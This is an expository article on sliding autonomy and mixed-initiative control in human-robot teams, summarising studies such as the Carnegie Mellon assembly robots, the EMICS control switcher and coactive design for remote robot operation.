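# Sliding autonomy and mixed-initiative control in teams of people and robots

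## Who controls what when people and robots work as a team

Sliding autonomy lets control of all or part of a task move between a person and a machine during the work. Engineers use it when a robot can do most of a job alone but has problems often enough that someone must be available to help.

In a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, three robots build a square frame out of four beams and four connectors. A crane holds a connector steady, a wheeled robot with an arm pushes the end of a beam into it, and a third robot carries the cameras that guide the other two. The connectors stand on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so the beam can push a connector away if the crane isn't bracing it. One person oversees the robots from a distance. The arm may miss the connector twice in a row, leaving the work stopped while the crane is still bracing the connector and the cameras are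 still pointed at the joint.

*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes the real team on which this scene is based. The person in the scene is a supervisor, who oversees one or more robots that mostly run themselves. The supervisor could guide the beam in with a joystick. This is teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance, and while it lasts the supervisor is also that robot's operator. The opposite extreme is full autonomy, in which the robot must resolve the difficulty itself or fail.

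Neither full teleoperation nor full autonomy works well for a job like this. A teleoperator usually sees the site through a camera with a narrow field of view, and may have to wait for the picture. A radio signal to Mars and back can take 40 minutes. Three teleoperated robots may also need three operators. With full autonomy, the problem is that programmers cannot foresee everything that might go wrong in an open environment. When Sellner and colleagues ran the assembly task both ways, the autonomous team was consistently faster and the teleoperated team more reliable. Two versions of sliding autonomy were nearly as fast as the autonomous team and more reliable. This was one task in one laboratory, but it is a fair illustration of why intermediate levels of autonomy can be useful.

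People do not always use a robot's autonomous functions. Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control*, reports that the crews at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant drove their robots entirely by hand because the industry did not trust the robots' various autonomous capabilities.

### What the terms mean

The level of autonomy is how much of a task the machine decides and does without a person, from none to all. Under sliding autonomy, that level can change during the work. Chiou calls this variable autonomy, and much of the literature calls it adjustable autonomy. Sellner and colleagues preferred "sliding" because "adjustable" suggested to them a level fixed before the work starts. That worry seems overdone, since the NASA paper from which they took the idea already defined adjustable autonomy as a change of level while the system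 operates. Hardin and Goodrich (2009) use the terms in a more troublesome way in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, reserving "adjustable autonomy" for systems where only the supervisor sets the level and "adaptive autonomy" for those where only the robot does. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check how each paper uses these terms.

Control schemes also differ in who can start a change of control. Under human-initiative control, only the person can, so a failing arm goes on failing until the supervisor notices and takes over. Under system-initiative control, the person steps in only when the machine requests help. Sellner and colleagues meant this for supervisors who have several teams or other duties to look after. Under mixed-initiative control, either side can start the change, so the arm can request help and the supervisor can also step in unasked. This suits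 a person with more time to watch.

A handover is the full transfer of control from one party to the other, from request to confirmation. A takeover is a handover from a machine to a person, and an override is a takeover that the machine did not request.

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin surveyed systems labeled mixed-initiative and found many in which the person could take control from the robot but the robot could never take it from the person. They propose a stricter test, under which initiative is mixed only when each member of the team has the authority to intervene and take it. A robot that may only ask for help would fail. Most people would probably accept that the crane can't take control from a person, but they might feel differently about a rover whose driver is about to tip it over.

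### Three questions that run together

"How autonomous is this robot?" can mean how much the robot does, who may change that, or who is responsible for the result. Over the field's history, part of researchers' work has been to distinguish these questions.

The best-known attempt to grade how much the machine does is a scale of ten levels from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. In paraphrase, the levels are:

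1. The person does the whole job up to the point of giving it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
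7. The computer does the whole job and must report what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides for itself whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person.

The scale combines different things in one numbering. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work, and only what it tells the person changes. Level 6 depends on the person's right to intervene, which belongs to the question of who may change things. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, similarly argues that the levels take the machine's capability for granted and describe who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting a behaviour. It illustrates the difference with a thermostat, which needs no human help with its task but can do almost nothing.

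A single number also can't show that a robot has different levels of autonomy for different parts of a job. The robot with the arm might drive itself to the next corner of the frame without telling anyone (level 8) but still need approval before it pushes a beam into place (level 5). Later taxonomies therefore assign separate levels to gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

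Work in space robotics clearly set out the idea of changing the level of autonomy in mid-task. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1999) planned for a crew with little time to spare. They pointed out that designers usually fixed a system's level of autonomy in advance, leaving the user at most a choice between automatic and manual. They wanted many levels, with the user, another system or the autonomous system itself able to switch between them. They also used "level" in several senses. A rover has more autonomy if it can act on "find evidence of stratification in a rock" than if it needs "go straight 10 meters". It also has more if it controls its instruments as well as its wheels, works without help for a year instead of a day, or can refuse a command that would damage it.

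One argument for keeping a person involved is that it makes the rover easier to build. Much of the effort in building a fully autonomous rover goes into handling situations it will probably never meet, and a rover that can call for help does not need to handle all of them alone.

Mixed initiative came instead from the study of conversation between people and computers. Jiang and Arkin trace the term to a 1970 teaching program by Carbonell that held a dialogue with students, and its use for teams of people and robots to a 1997 paper by Kortenkamp and colleagues. The classic treatment for software is Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Its example was LookOut, an assistant that read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want a calendar appointment. Depending on that estimate and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut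 did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment. The user could also call it up with a click, so either side could begin.

These problems have recurred in software agents built on language models. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices such an agent faces (when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control) and describes them as established problems in adjustable autonomy.

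The question designers most easily leave out is who answers for the result, because they can build the software without settling it. In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Beller, Flemisch and colleagues treat ability, authority, control and responsibility as four distinct concepts, and a person can have some of these without the others. Suppose the supervisor frees the stuck arm, returns it to automatic running and turns to the crane, and the arm then drops the beam. The robot had control. The supervisor had the authority to stop it, meaning the right to decide or act on the task at that moment, but had no real ability to do so in time while looking at the crane. The employer or a court may still hold the supervisor responsible.

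Under system-initiative control, a supervisor may intervene only when the robot signals for help, and so cannot prevent a failure that the robot has not detected. If the supervisor is still held responsible for the damage, the design has denied them the authority they needed to prevent it.

Inagaki and Sheridan dispute the usual remedy, which is to give the human final authority in every case. They argue that the right choice depends on the context, because people have limited capabilities and because authority and responsibility are linked. The argument carries some weight coming from Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten levels. It shows that a designer has to justify giving final authority to either the human or the machine in each case, not that machines should generally have it.

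### Why a team is harder than one robot

Most early work on sliding autonomy paired one person with one robot. Sellner and colleagues identify three difficulties that arise when the person works with a team of robots, all because nobody can follow everything at once.

Someone watching a single robot can usually see trouble coming, but someone watching three will miss some of it, so the robots have to be able to ask for help at sensible moments. Asking too readily turns the supervisor back into a full-time operator, and asking too late delays every machine waiting for the robot that needs help. To address this, the Carnegie Mellon system recorded how long the robots and the person each took over a given subtask and used those records to predict which would finish sooner.

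The person who answers the call then starts with little situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around a robot, what it means and what is likely to follow. A supervisor who has spent ten minutes on the crane, for example, knows very little about the arm's situation. Rebuilding that awareness is slow. Chiou cites a study by Yanco and Drury in which operators of remote robots spent around 30% of their time working out the robot's situation, without advancing the task. A supervisor of several robots has to repeat some of that work at every change of attention. Mirsky and colleagues describe the same weakness in human oversight of software agents, where passing a decision up to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

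The third difficulty is that helping one robot can disrupt the others. While the arm pushes, the crane has to keep bracing until the beam is in. If both robots are running on their own, the arm's program can signal the crane when the beam is in place. Once a person is moving the arm by joystick, that program may no longer be running, so the crane may not get the signal. It might then wait indefinitely, or release too early and let the connector roll.

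If a system can only hand over a whole robot, the robot stops monitoring the task when a person takes over the steering. Sellner and colleagues dealt with this by making doing a task and monitoring it separate components, so that either can be handed over without the other. The supervisor can then steer the beam while the robots keep checking whether it has docked, and the crane still gets its signal. This is why the group stressed how finely its system divided control.

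### Switching control or blending it

In all these examples, only one party at a time controls each piece of the work. Researchers call this traded control, or switching. In shared control, or blending, the person and the machine both act on the same movement at once. Sellner and colleagues describe, for example, a class of factory assembly machines called cobots. The worker pushes the load and the machine steers it to the right place, so neither can do the job if the other stops.

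The word "share" can be confusing here. Dorais and colleagues describe an astronaut as sharing control of a rover by operating its camera while the rover keeps driving. Under the definitions above, this is switching applied to part of the robot, because only the astronaut commands the camera and only the rover commands the wheels. Their safeguard against a driver overturning the rover is closer to blending, since the driver and the rover both help control the same motion.

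Whether people and machines should blend their control (shared control) or switch it between them (traded control) is still disputed in at least one field. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the question as a debate about the pitfalls of automation in cars. Blending requires the person's continuous participation, which a driver can give to one car but a supervisor cannot give to each of several robots. What follows therefore deals mainly with switching.

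### The order of the design decisions

A designer who chooses to switch control between people and robots must then make several decisions, each of which limits the next. The first is how to divide the task into pieces, such as steering the beam and checking that it has docked. If the task can't be divided, the smallest thing that can be handed over is control of a whole robot. For each piece, the designer then decides who may start a change of control, which determines the kind of timing rule the robot needs. A rule for when a robot may take control from a person must be much more cautious than a rule for when it may ask for a change.

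The designer next decides how the handover works, including how each side learns who now has control and what safe state the machine waits in. A safe state is a condition, often standing still, in which the machine can do no harm. The designer can estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at once, only after learning how long handovers take and how often the robots need them. If the designer picks that number first, perhaps because the budget allows for a single supervisor, all the earlier decisions have to fit it.

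Where the team works can also change who should control what. A collapsed building and a field of crops differ in how good the radio link is, how much harm a delay does and who might be standing nearby. The law may also require a person to hold authority that the designer had meant to give to the machine, so it helps to read the rules before building anything. Testing has to wait until the whole arrangement is in place, including supervisors who are busy with one robot when another gets stuck.

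## Dividing the work so that parts of it can change hands

Designers often start dividing a task with the four functions in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000): gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. They choose a level of autonomy for each function separately. For example, when a rover looks for a way across rubble, its cameras gather information, one program turns the pictures into a map of slopes and holes, another picks a route, and the motors drive the rover along it. A person could choose the route and leave everything else to the rover.

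Designers can also use the model to debate one function at a time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied it to soldiers supervising several uncrewed vehicles. They proposed a high level of automation for gathering and interpreting information, but were more cautious about automating decisions. One reason for caution is that a person can catch a mistake in a map before anything moves, but may have no time to catch a bad decision if the robot also acts on it.

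The four functions make a good checklist for one robot, but in a team, one robot may gather the information that another needs to act. A person who takes over the first robot can therefore disable the second.

### How the assembly team divided its tasks

The Carnegie Mellon assembly team has this problem. Only its camera robot, the Roving Eye, can sense where things are, which it does by reading bar codes attached to the beams, the connectors and the other robots. The Crane is strong but imprecise, and it braces a connector by lowering a hollow square over it. The Mobile Manipulator, the wheeled robot with the arm, holds each beam with an electromagnet. Sellner and colleagues put the cameras on a separate robot because a beam could block the view from the arm.

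To build one side of the square, the team docks one end of a beam in a braced connector. The Crane and the Roving Eye then move to the other end, which the team docks the same way, and the Mobile Manipulator moves on to receive the next beam. Without human help, the robots averaged 7.3 minutes per side and failed on about one side in four.

Each robot's software breaks large tasks into smaller ones, and a task on one robot can wait for a task on another. For example, the Roving Eye cannot leave for the next corner until the Mobile Manipulator has finished docking, because the Mobile Manipulator uses the Roving Eye's data to steer its arm.

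Almost every task has the separate doing and monitoring components already described. The monitoring component detects failures as well as completion.

In docking, it can make sense for the robot to act and the person to monitor. The arm docks beams well, but the software sometimes can't tell whether a beam is in, and a person watching the video often can. The software can't always tell because the clearance between beam and connector is about as small as the error in the Roving Eye's measurements.

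The roles are reversed in the search for a lost bar code. The software can only search blindly over a grid, but a person who understands the layout can point the camera at likely places. The software still does the monitoring, because the person can't easily tell when it has recognized a bar code. The person controls only the camera mount, while the software continues to control the Roving Eye's wheels. When the search ends, the mount returns to its previous mode.

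This division is coarser than the four functions but probably more useful for handovers, because the main information the other robots need is when a task is complete.

If the person takes over the Crane to brace a connector, the Roving Eye keeps tracking the Crane. Once its software detects that the connector is braced, the plan resumes automatically. The Mobile Manipulator brings up the beam, the Roving Eye turns to the beam's tip, and the Crane stays where it is. The person can brace the connector however they like, because the software checks only for the result.

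The person has that freedom only within the task. If they do other jobs first, undo earlier work or change the plan, the robots lose coordination. For example, a person might notice a crooked beam and pull it out before bracing the next connector. The software is checking only whether the connector is braced, so the robots would probably carry on as if the beam were still there.

The software has few ways to recover from this because it follows a fixed order of tasks, and it can retry a failed task but can't make a new plan. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a follow-up paper by Simmons, Singh and colleagues in the same group, acknowledges that the software assumes the person finishes the requested task and immediately returns control. The person may have given up, done extra work, or finished the task in a way that breaks the assumptions behind the next step. The group wanted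 the software to work out what the person intends, which is much harder than checking whether a connector is braced.

Simmons and colleagues also write that an operator can intervene only by taking complete control of a robot. This is hard to reconcile with the 2006 design, which could hand over control of the camera mount without the wheels. They probably mean that the person had to do a task by hand or leave it alone. They planned to let the operator tell the robots to use a different connector, or to build the left side first, and then quickly return control.

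### Designing for help as well as handovers

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) build a method around this kind of partial help. They argue that assigning tasks to people and machines isn't enough for good teamwork, even if the assignments change during the work, because one party's work depends on the other's. Their method starts from those dependencies.

A dependency is hard if the work can't go ahead without help, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. It is soft if the robot could manage alone but would be faster or more reliable with help. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage soft dependencies, though they offer this only as an observation.

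Help can also create new dependencies. Their example is a blind person who needs a guide dog to navigate and, because of the dog, also needs a way to control where it goes.

Each helping relationship has three kinds of requirement:

- **Observability:** each party can see what it needs to know about the other, the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions.
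- **Directability:** each party can influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is to have enough of each, since too much information can be as bad as too little.

The designer finds these requirements by filling in an interdependence table. Its rows list the task's steps and the abilities each step requires. Its columns list the ways to staff the task, with one party performing each step and the others supporting. For the performer, green means able, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means only partly able, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means help that improves efficiency, yellow means help that improves reliability, orange means help the performer must have, and red means no useful help. Using the same colors for two scales seems likely to confuse people, so words may be safer.

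The group used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot with a network delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The operator could easily recognize the hose, so instead of writing software to do it, the team had the operator mark the hose's position by dragging a virtual hose into place on the screen. The operator could do little to help the robot balance because of the delay, so the team put a lot of work into making its walking reliable.

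To automate the grasp, the team first recorded the actions of a successful grasp as a script and played it back, but this failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script ran without pauses, so the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then had the script play one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement. The operator could now spot a problem, but fixing it still meant stopping and writing a new script. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. The operator used 50 scripts over the five hose runs in the contest. Half needed intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight.

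Keeping a crude backup control also helped. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without the option of moving individual joints.

The team won with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up. A contest result doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the skill of the people using it, and Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The history of the script is better evidence of the method's value, because the task stayed the same while the team changed what the operator could see and direct.

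### A table for opening a door

Suppose a one-armed robot has to open a door in a damaged building while a person outside supervises by radio. The ratings below are invented for illustration, and a real team would need to base its own on trials.

| Step | Robot's ability to do it | Value of the person's help | What the person must see | What the robot must do predictably | What the person must be able to direct |
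|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Unreliable in dust and poor light | Improves reliability | The camera picture and the robot's guess | Show its guess before reaching | Correct the guess |
| Judge whether opening the door is safe | Partly able: can measure heat but can't judge the risk of collapse | Required | The door frame, the ceiling and the heat reading | Stop and wait for an answer | Approve, refuse or request another view |
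| Grip the handle | Unreliable | Improves reliability | The hand and handle from a clear angle | Show the planned movement first | Reposition the hand or move single joints |
| Turn the handle and push | Able | None during the push, because the radio delay is too long | The force and the angle of the door | Stop by itself at a set force | Set the force limit beforehand |
| Confirm that the door is open and will stay open | Unreliable, because the arm blocks the camera | Improves reliability | The doorway past the arm | Wait for confirmation before driving through | Order another push or a retreat |

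When a robot opens a door, a remote person can take over finding the handle, gripping it or checking the doorway. The safety judgment always needs a person, so the robot has to be able to wait for that judgment, even if the radio link fails. The robot should push the door itself, because a remote person would learn too late that the door was resisting.

The full method also requires columns in which the person performs each step and the robot helps. For example, if the person steers the hand toward the handle, the robot can warn them before the arm reaches its limit. Designers could easily overlook this kind of help if they assume the robot stops contributing when a person takes over.

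A second robot with a camera would add another column to the table. The robot could stand to one side and give the person a clear view of the grip and the doorway, much as the Roving Eye does for the assembly team. It would then have to stay there until the door was open, even if the supervisor wanted it elsewhere. This is the guide-dog problem again, and it is easy to miss if each robot has its own table.

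### Whether numbered levels help

The door table doesn't give the robot an overall level of autonomy. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that such levels mislead designers. Bradshaw and one of those colleagues, Johnson, also worked on coactive design, so they were criticizing a rival to their own approach. But they had support from a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating definitions of levels, partly because different parts of a job can have different levels at the same time.

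Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels lead designers to think a machine can replace a human activity without changing the rest of the work. They add that it is often unclear which of two behaviors belongs at the higher level, and that levels reveal little about how people and machines can help each other and give engineers little guidance on what to build.

"Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA didn't fully use the capabilities of its early Mars rovers because failure would have been so costly. A robot with more freedom than ability, on the other hand, is likely to cause accidents. A single autonomy rating can't distinguish these cases. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) still describes "autonomy" as conceptually ambiguous in the field's research.

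In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and whether the levels model predicts much.

Defenders of levels have mostly responded by making them more flexible. Wickens, who helped create the four-function model, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of the concerns about using it in design. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, treats the level as one design choice alongside what to automate and when, and uses only a few named levels. These run from fully manual control, through help with carrying out actions and then with decisions, to supervisory control and full autonomy.

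A short list like this helps a busy supervisor tell a robot how to behave, a use that the critics mostly don't discuss. Someone overseeing four robots can't adjust every row of a table for each one. For the door, three modes might be enough. In the first, the robot opens the door and stops only for the safety judgment and the final check. In the second, it asks for approval before every step. In the third, the person moves the arm to the handle and the robot does the pushing. Each mode groups settings from the table under a name that a tired person can remember.

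The case for such modes rests more on common sense than on experiments, and there is some evidence against them. Johnson and colleagues' operator could become more involved on difficult ground without a major change of mode, which the team counted as an advantage. But that operator had only one robot. For a supervisor with several, a few modes are probably worth the lost flexibility, provided the designer works out the table first. A designer who picks the modes first could easily create one in which the robot pushes open a door that nobody has judged safe.

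## Choosing who may start a change of control

For each task that can pass between a person and a robot, the designer has to decide whether the person may take control without waiting for a request, whether the robot may ask the person to take control, and whether the robot may take control from the person. The label "mixed-initiative" doesn't specify all three permissions, since people use it both for robots that can only ask the person to take control and for robots that can take control themselves.

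### Four arrangements for the assembly team

Sellner and colleagues had their assembly robots build one side of the square under full autonomy, system-initiative control, mixed-initiative control and full teleoperation. They had hoped to recruit novices, but after 14 hours of training the novices were still three times slower than experts, so two members of the project served as users. Each built 12 sides by teleoperation, 16 under system-initiative control and 20 under mixed-initiative control, in random order. Another 24 runs under full autonomy brought the total to 120.

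The users sat facing away from the robots. They saw video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and a computer drawing of how the parts lay, and they steered by pushing, pulling and twisting a puck-like knob. Under system-initiative control, the user worked on something unrelated, with the screen and video off, until a sound signaled a request for help. Under mixed-initiative control, the user had no other task, watched throughout, and was told to take over whenever they could finish a subtask faster than the robots.

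The robots working on their own succeeded in 75% of runs, and the teleoperators in 96%. Success rates for the two forms of sliding autonomy were generally in between. Average times were 729 to 911 seconds for teleoperation and 437 to 492 seconds for the other three arrangements.

Those times leave out the failed runs, which makes the autonomous team look faster than it was. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the team starts again, the autonomous robots need about 580 seconds per finished side. That is still well below the teleoperators' best time. Full teleoperation therefore makes sense only where a failure is much worse than having to try again, as it might be if a loose connector drifted away in orbit. Sliding autonomy is easier to justify, because it added at most about a minute to the average run.

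One user took longer on average when free to intervene than when limited to answering requests. Sellner and colleagues suggest that this user was overeager and stepped in when the robots would have finished sooner. The instructions made this more likely because they relied on the user to judge who would be faster. But the difference was not statistically significant and came from one person, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

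Under system-initiative control, the same user succeeded no more often than the robots did alone. This could happen if the robots detected few of the failures they needed help with.

Teleoperation scored about twice as high as either form of sliding autonomy on a standard workload questionnaire. An earlier paper from the same project, *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005), had described the operator's mental demand as directly proportional to the gain in efficiency. The two users in the later experiment didn't fit that relationship. Under system-initiative control, one reported a low workload and the other found it frustrating.

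The likely reason is that the software immediately assigned a subtask to the user if their record on it was better than the robots'. It could therefore call a strong user back almost as soon as they had returned to their other work. It might call a weak user only a few times in a quarter of an hour, which some people would find restful and others tedious.

Sellner and colleagues prefer system-initiative control when the operator and the robots are about equally skilled, the robots can do much of the job alone, and they reliably detect their own errors. It also suits a site with many robot teams, because a few operators can then cover all of them, though with a slightly lower success rate. Weak operators can cover several teams too, but the robots have to be more capable because these operators can give them only limited help.

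The group often prefers mixed-initiative control when the operator is very skilled. The robots ask for help just as often, but the operator has more control over their own workload. If the robots don't detect most of their failures, the group prefers mixed-initiative control regardless of the operator's skill.

The experiment supports only part of this sensible advice, because it changed two things at once. The user who could only answer requests was also busy and couldn't see the robots, while the user who could step in was watching all the time. Any gain in reliability could have come from the watching, the freedom to step in, or both. A busy supervisor would probably gain little from permission to step in, because they would rarely notice the right moment.

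### EMICS, a switcher that takes control

The assembly robots could only ask for control to change. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes software, built by a group at the University of Birmingham, that changes control without asking. The software, called the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS), works with a single wheeled robot of the kind that might inspect a damaged building.

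The robot has two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drives it with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks a destination on a map and the robot drives there by itself. The operator can switch levels at any time by pressing a button, and EMICS can also switch them in either direction.

EMICS makes this decision by measuring progress. The "expert" in its name is a route-planning program that runs alongside the robot's own navigation. This program has an idealized map that leaves out unexpected obstacles and sensor noise. From the robot's position and destination, it works out the best route and how fast an unhindered robot would be moving along it. EMICS then subtracts the robot's actual forward speed, *s_R*, from the expert's speed, *s_E*, to get the error at that moment:

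*e_t = s_E − s_R*

A robot may slow down briefly for harmless reasons, so EMICS uses a running average:

*E_t = 0.06 × e_t + 0.94 × E_(t−1)*

Each new measurement makes up 6% of the average, and the previous average makes up the rest. The error can't exceed 0.1 meters per second, because the robot's limited acceleration restricts how far the expert's speed can differ from the current one. In the original design, EMICS changed the level once the average passed 0.07 meters per second. If an operator turns away and the robot stops, the average climbs from zero and crosses that threshold at the twentieth measurement.

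Chiou and colleagues based the threshold on people's behavior. They took recordings from an earlier experiment in which only the operator could change the level of autonomy, and replayed them with many combinations of threshold and averaging weight. They kept the combination whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own, penalizing every switch that matched none of the operators' switches. The threshold of 0.07 is therefore roughly the loss of speed at which operators had decided that something was wrong.

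In a small pilot with the plain threshold, EMICS switched so often that it got in the way. The group replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large". "Large" now begins at 0.065 meters per second and applies fully from 0.085. EMICS changes the level only if the error is large and the robot isn't reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting itself out of a tight space. With these settings, "large" outweighs "medium" from about 0.074 meters per second, barely above the old threshold, so the exception for reversing may have helped more than the fuzzy logic.

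When progress slows, EMICS gives control to whichever party doesn't have it, without diagnosing the cause. The design assumes that this party can do better and that both will accept the change.

### EMICS in simulation

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 meter arena and back again. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the laser scanner that the robot uses to navigate. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of pictured objects were the same object rotated, and had instructions to put this task ahead of driving. The noise therefore impaired the robot, and the task distracted the operator, once in each direction.

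Each person did one run under mixed-initiative control and one in which only EMICS could change the level. The second arrangement differs from system-initiative control because EMICS imposed the change instead of requesting it. For human-initiative control, Chiou and colleagues used the same people's results from the earlier experiment.

| Average per run | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Only EMICS switches |
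|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time to finish a set of pictures | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher means harder) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed-initiative control had a large lead of 44 seconds over human-initiative control here, but everyone had done their human-initiative run seven months earlier, so they had more practice by the time they used EMICS. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result.

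The comparison between the two EMICS arrangements is fairer because the researchers varied which one people tried first. Letting the operator switch as well saved 18 seconds but slightly raised workload. This is modest evidence that letting a person step in helps even when the software already monitors for problems.

EMICS started only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in an average mixed-initiative run, and for four of the 16 people it started none. People who had switched often under human-initiative control also did so under mixed-initiative control. But when only EMICS could switch, about three changes were enough to get through the course. Much of people's switching seems to reflect personal habit more than the needs of the task.

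EMICS may have helped mainly by letting participants safely look away from the robot. Most said they trusted it to take over if necessary. One said that even if they completely neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

### EMICS in a real building

The second experiment used a real robot in a corridor and two offices at the university. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the simulated experiment. They had to find victims and hazard signs, with a toy meerkat standing in for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After searching each area, the operator marked their finds on a paper floor plan. A box that was missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

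Everyone tried teleoperation, human-initiative control and mixed-initiative control, and the order varied from person to person. This time practice could not favor one arrangement.

| Average per run | Teleoperation | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload score (higher means harder) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of level | none possible | 9.1 | 15.1 |

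Human-initiative control was significantly faster than teleoperation. The time for mixed-initiative control was between the two and did not differ significantly from either. EMICS did not show the advantage it had shown in simulation.

Chiou and colleagues mainly blame struggles over control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, although they had set the center of the room as the robot's destination. EMICS detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back. EMICS started 3.4 changes of control per run, compared with 1.3 in simulation.

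Runs in which EMICS started more changes also took longer. The struggles over control may have slowed people down, or EMICS may have stepped in more often for people who were already doing badly. The correlation alone can't show which, but the participants' comments suggest the first explanation. Many felt that EMICS restricted their driving and was sometimes intrusive, and others thought it redundant because they could easily change the level of autonomy themselves.

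### Whether the robot should be able to take control

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), a later study of the same switcher, makes the advantage in simulation look even more doubtful. It tested ten people under human-initiative control and another ten under mixed-initiative control. Each person drove the same simulated search course five times. Both groups got faster with practice, and on the fifth run the human-initiative group averaged 280.1 seconds and the mixed-initiative group 281.6.

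The times varied little within each group, so a true difference of more than about seven seconds is unlikely. The course was shorter than the earlier one and disrupted the driving less, so the two experiments aren't fully comparable. Still, practice probably explains much of the earlier 44-second lead. By the fifth run, EMICS was starting only 0.6 changes on average, so in many runs the two arrangements were practically the same.

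According to the 2023 study, mixed-initiative control could still be useful when the operator can't act. For example, the robot could switch to autonomy and drive back to base if the radio link fails, or carry on with the task if the operator is too overwhelmed to give commands. Chiou and colleagues make the same argument and acknowledge that their experiments did not test it. The argument is a good reason to let a robot take control when the operator is absent, but a much weaker one when the operator is busy driving.

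Leaving the switching to the robot may also make the operator less aware of what is happening. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* found that robot-initiative control made the task more efficient and reduced the operator's workload, but left operators with poorer situation awareness. Human-initiative control had the opposite effects. An operator who has lost track of the robot is less likely to notice when it makes a bad switch, so poor awareness matters most where the robot makes mistakes that only a person can catch.

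### Letting the robot lead

Control can also pass back and forth within a single mode, and then the designer must choose who normally leads. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) compared two such modes on robots at the Idaho National Laboratory. In safe mode, the person drives and the robot intervenes only to avoid a collision. In shared mode, the robot drives and the person can temporarily redirect it with a joystick. Each participant used only one mode, so the experiments show who should lead but did not test switching between modes.

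The first experiment took place at a science exposition, with 107 visitors aged 3 to 78. None had driven the robot before, and they got no practice. They had 60 seconds to find five objects, including two mannequins and a stuffed dog. Visitors found an average of 2.87 objects when the robot led and 2.35 when they drove it themselves.

One possible explanation was that driving had overloaded the visitors. To test this, Bruemmer and colleagues ran another experiment in which 120 volunteers worked in teams of six. Two people drove, two operated the camera, and two navigated with a map that showed where three mannequins were. Even with the work divided, teams finished sooner when the robot led, in 466.8 seconds compared with 641.1, and made fewer driving errors, 16.8 compared with 25.1. There were only 20 teams, ten for each mode, but the difference is large.

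In these results, the robot drove better than people who had never driven it, which matters if the operators will be volunteers or emergency workers with little training. Skilled operators may do better if they stay in charge. Sellner and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen, Goodrich and Crandall in which one person worked with three mapping robots. More autonomy tended to reduce that person's workload, but pure teleoperation gave the best performance.

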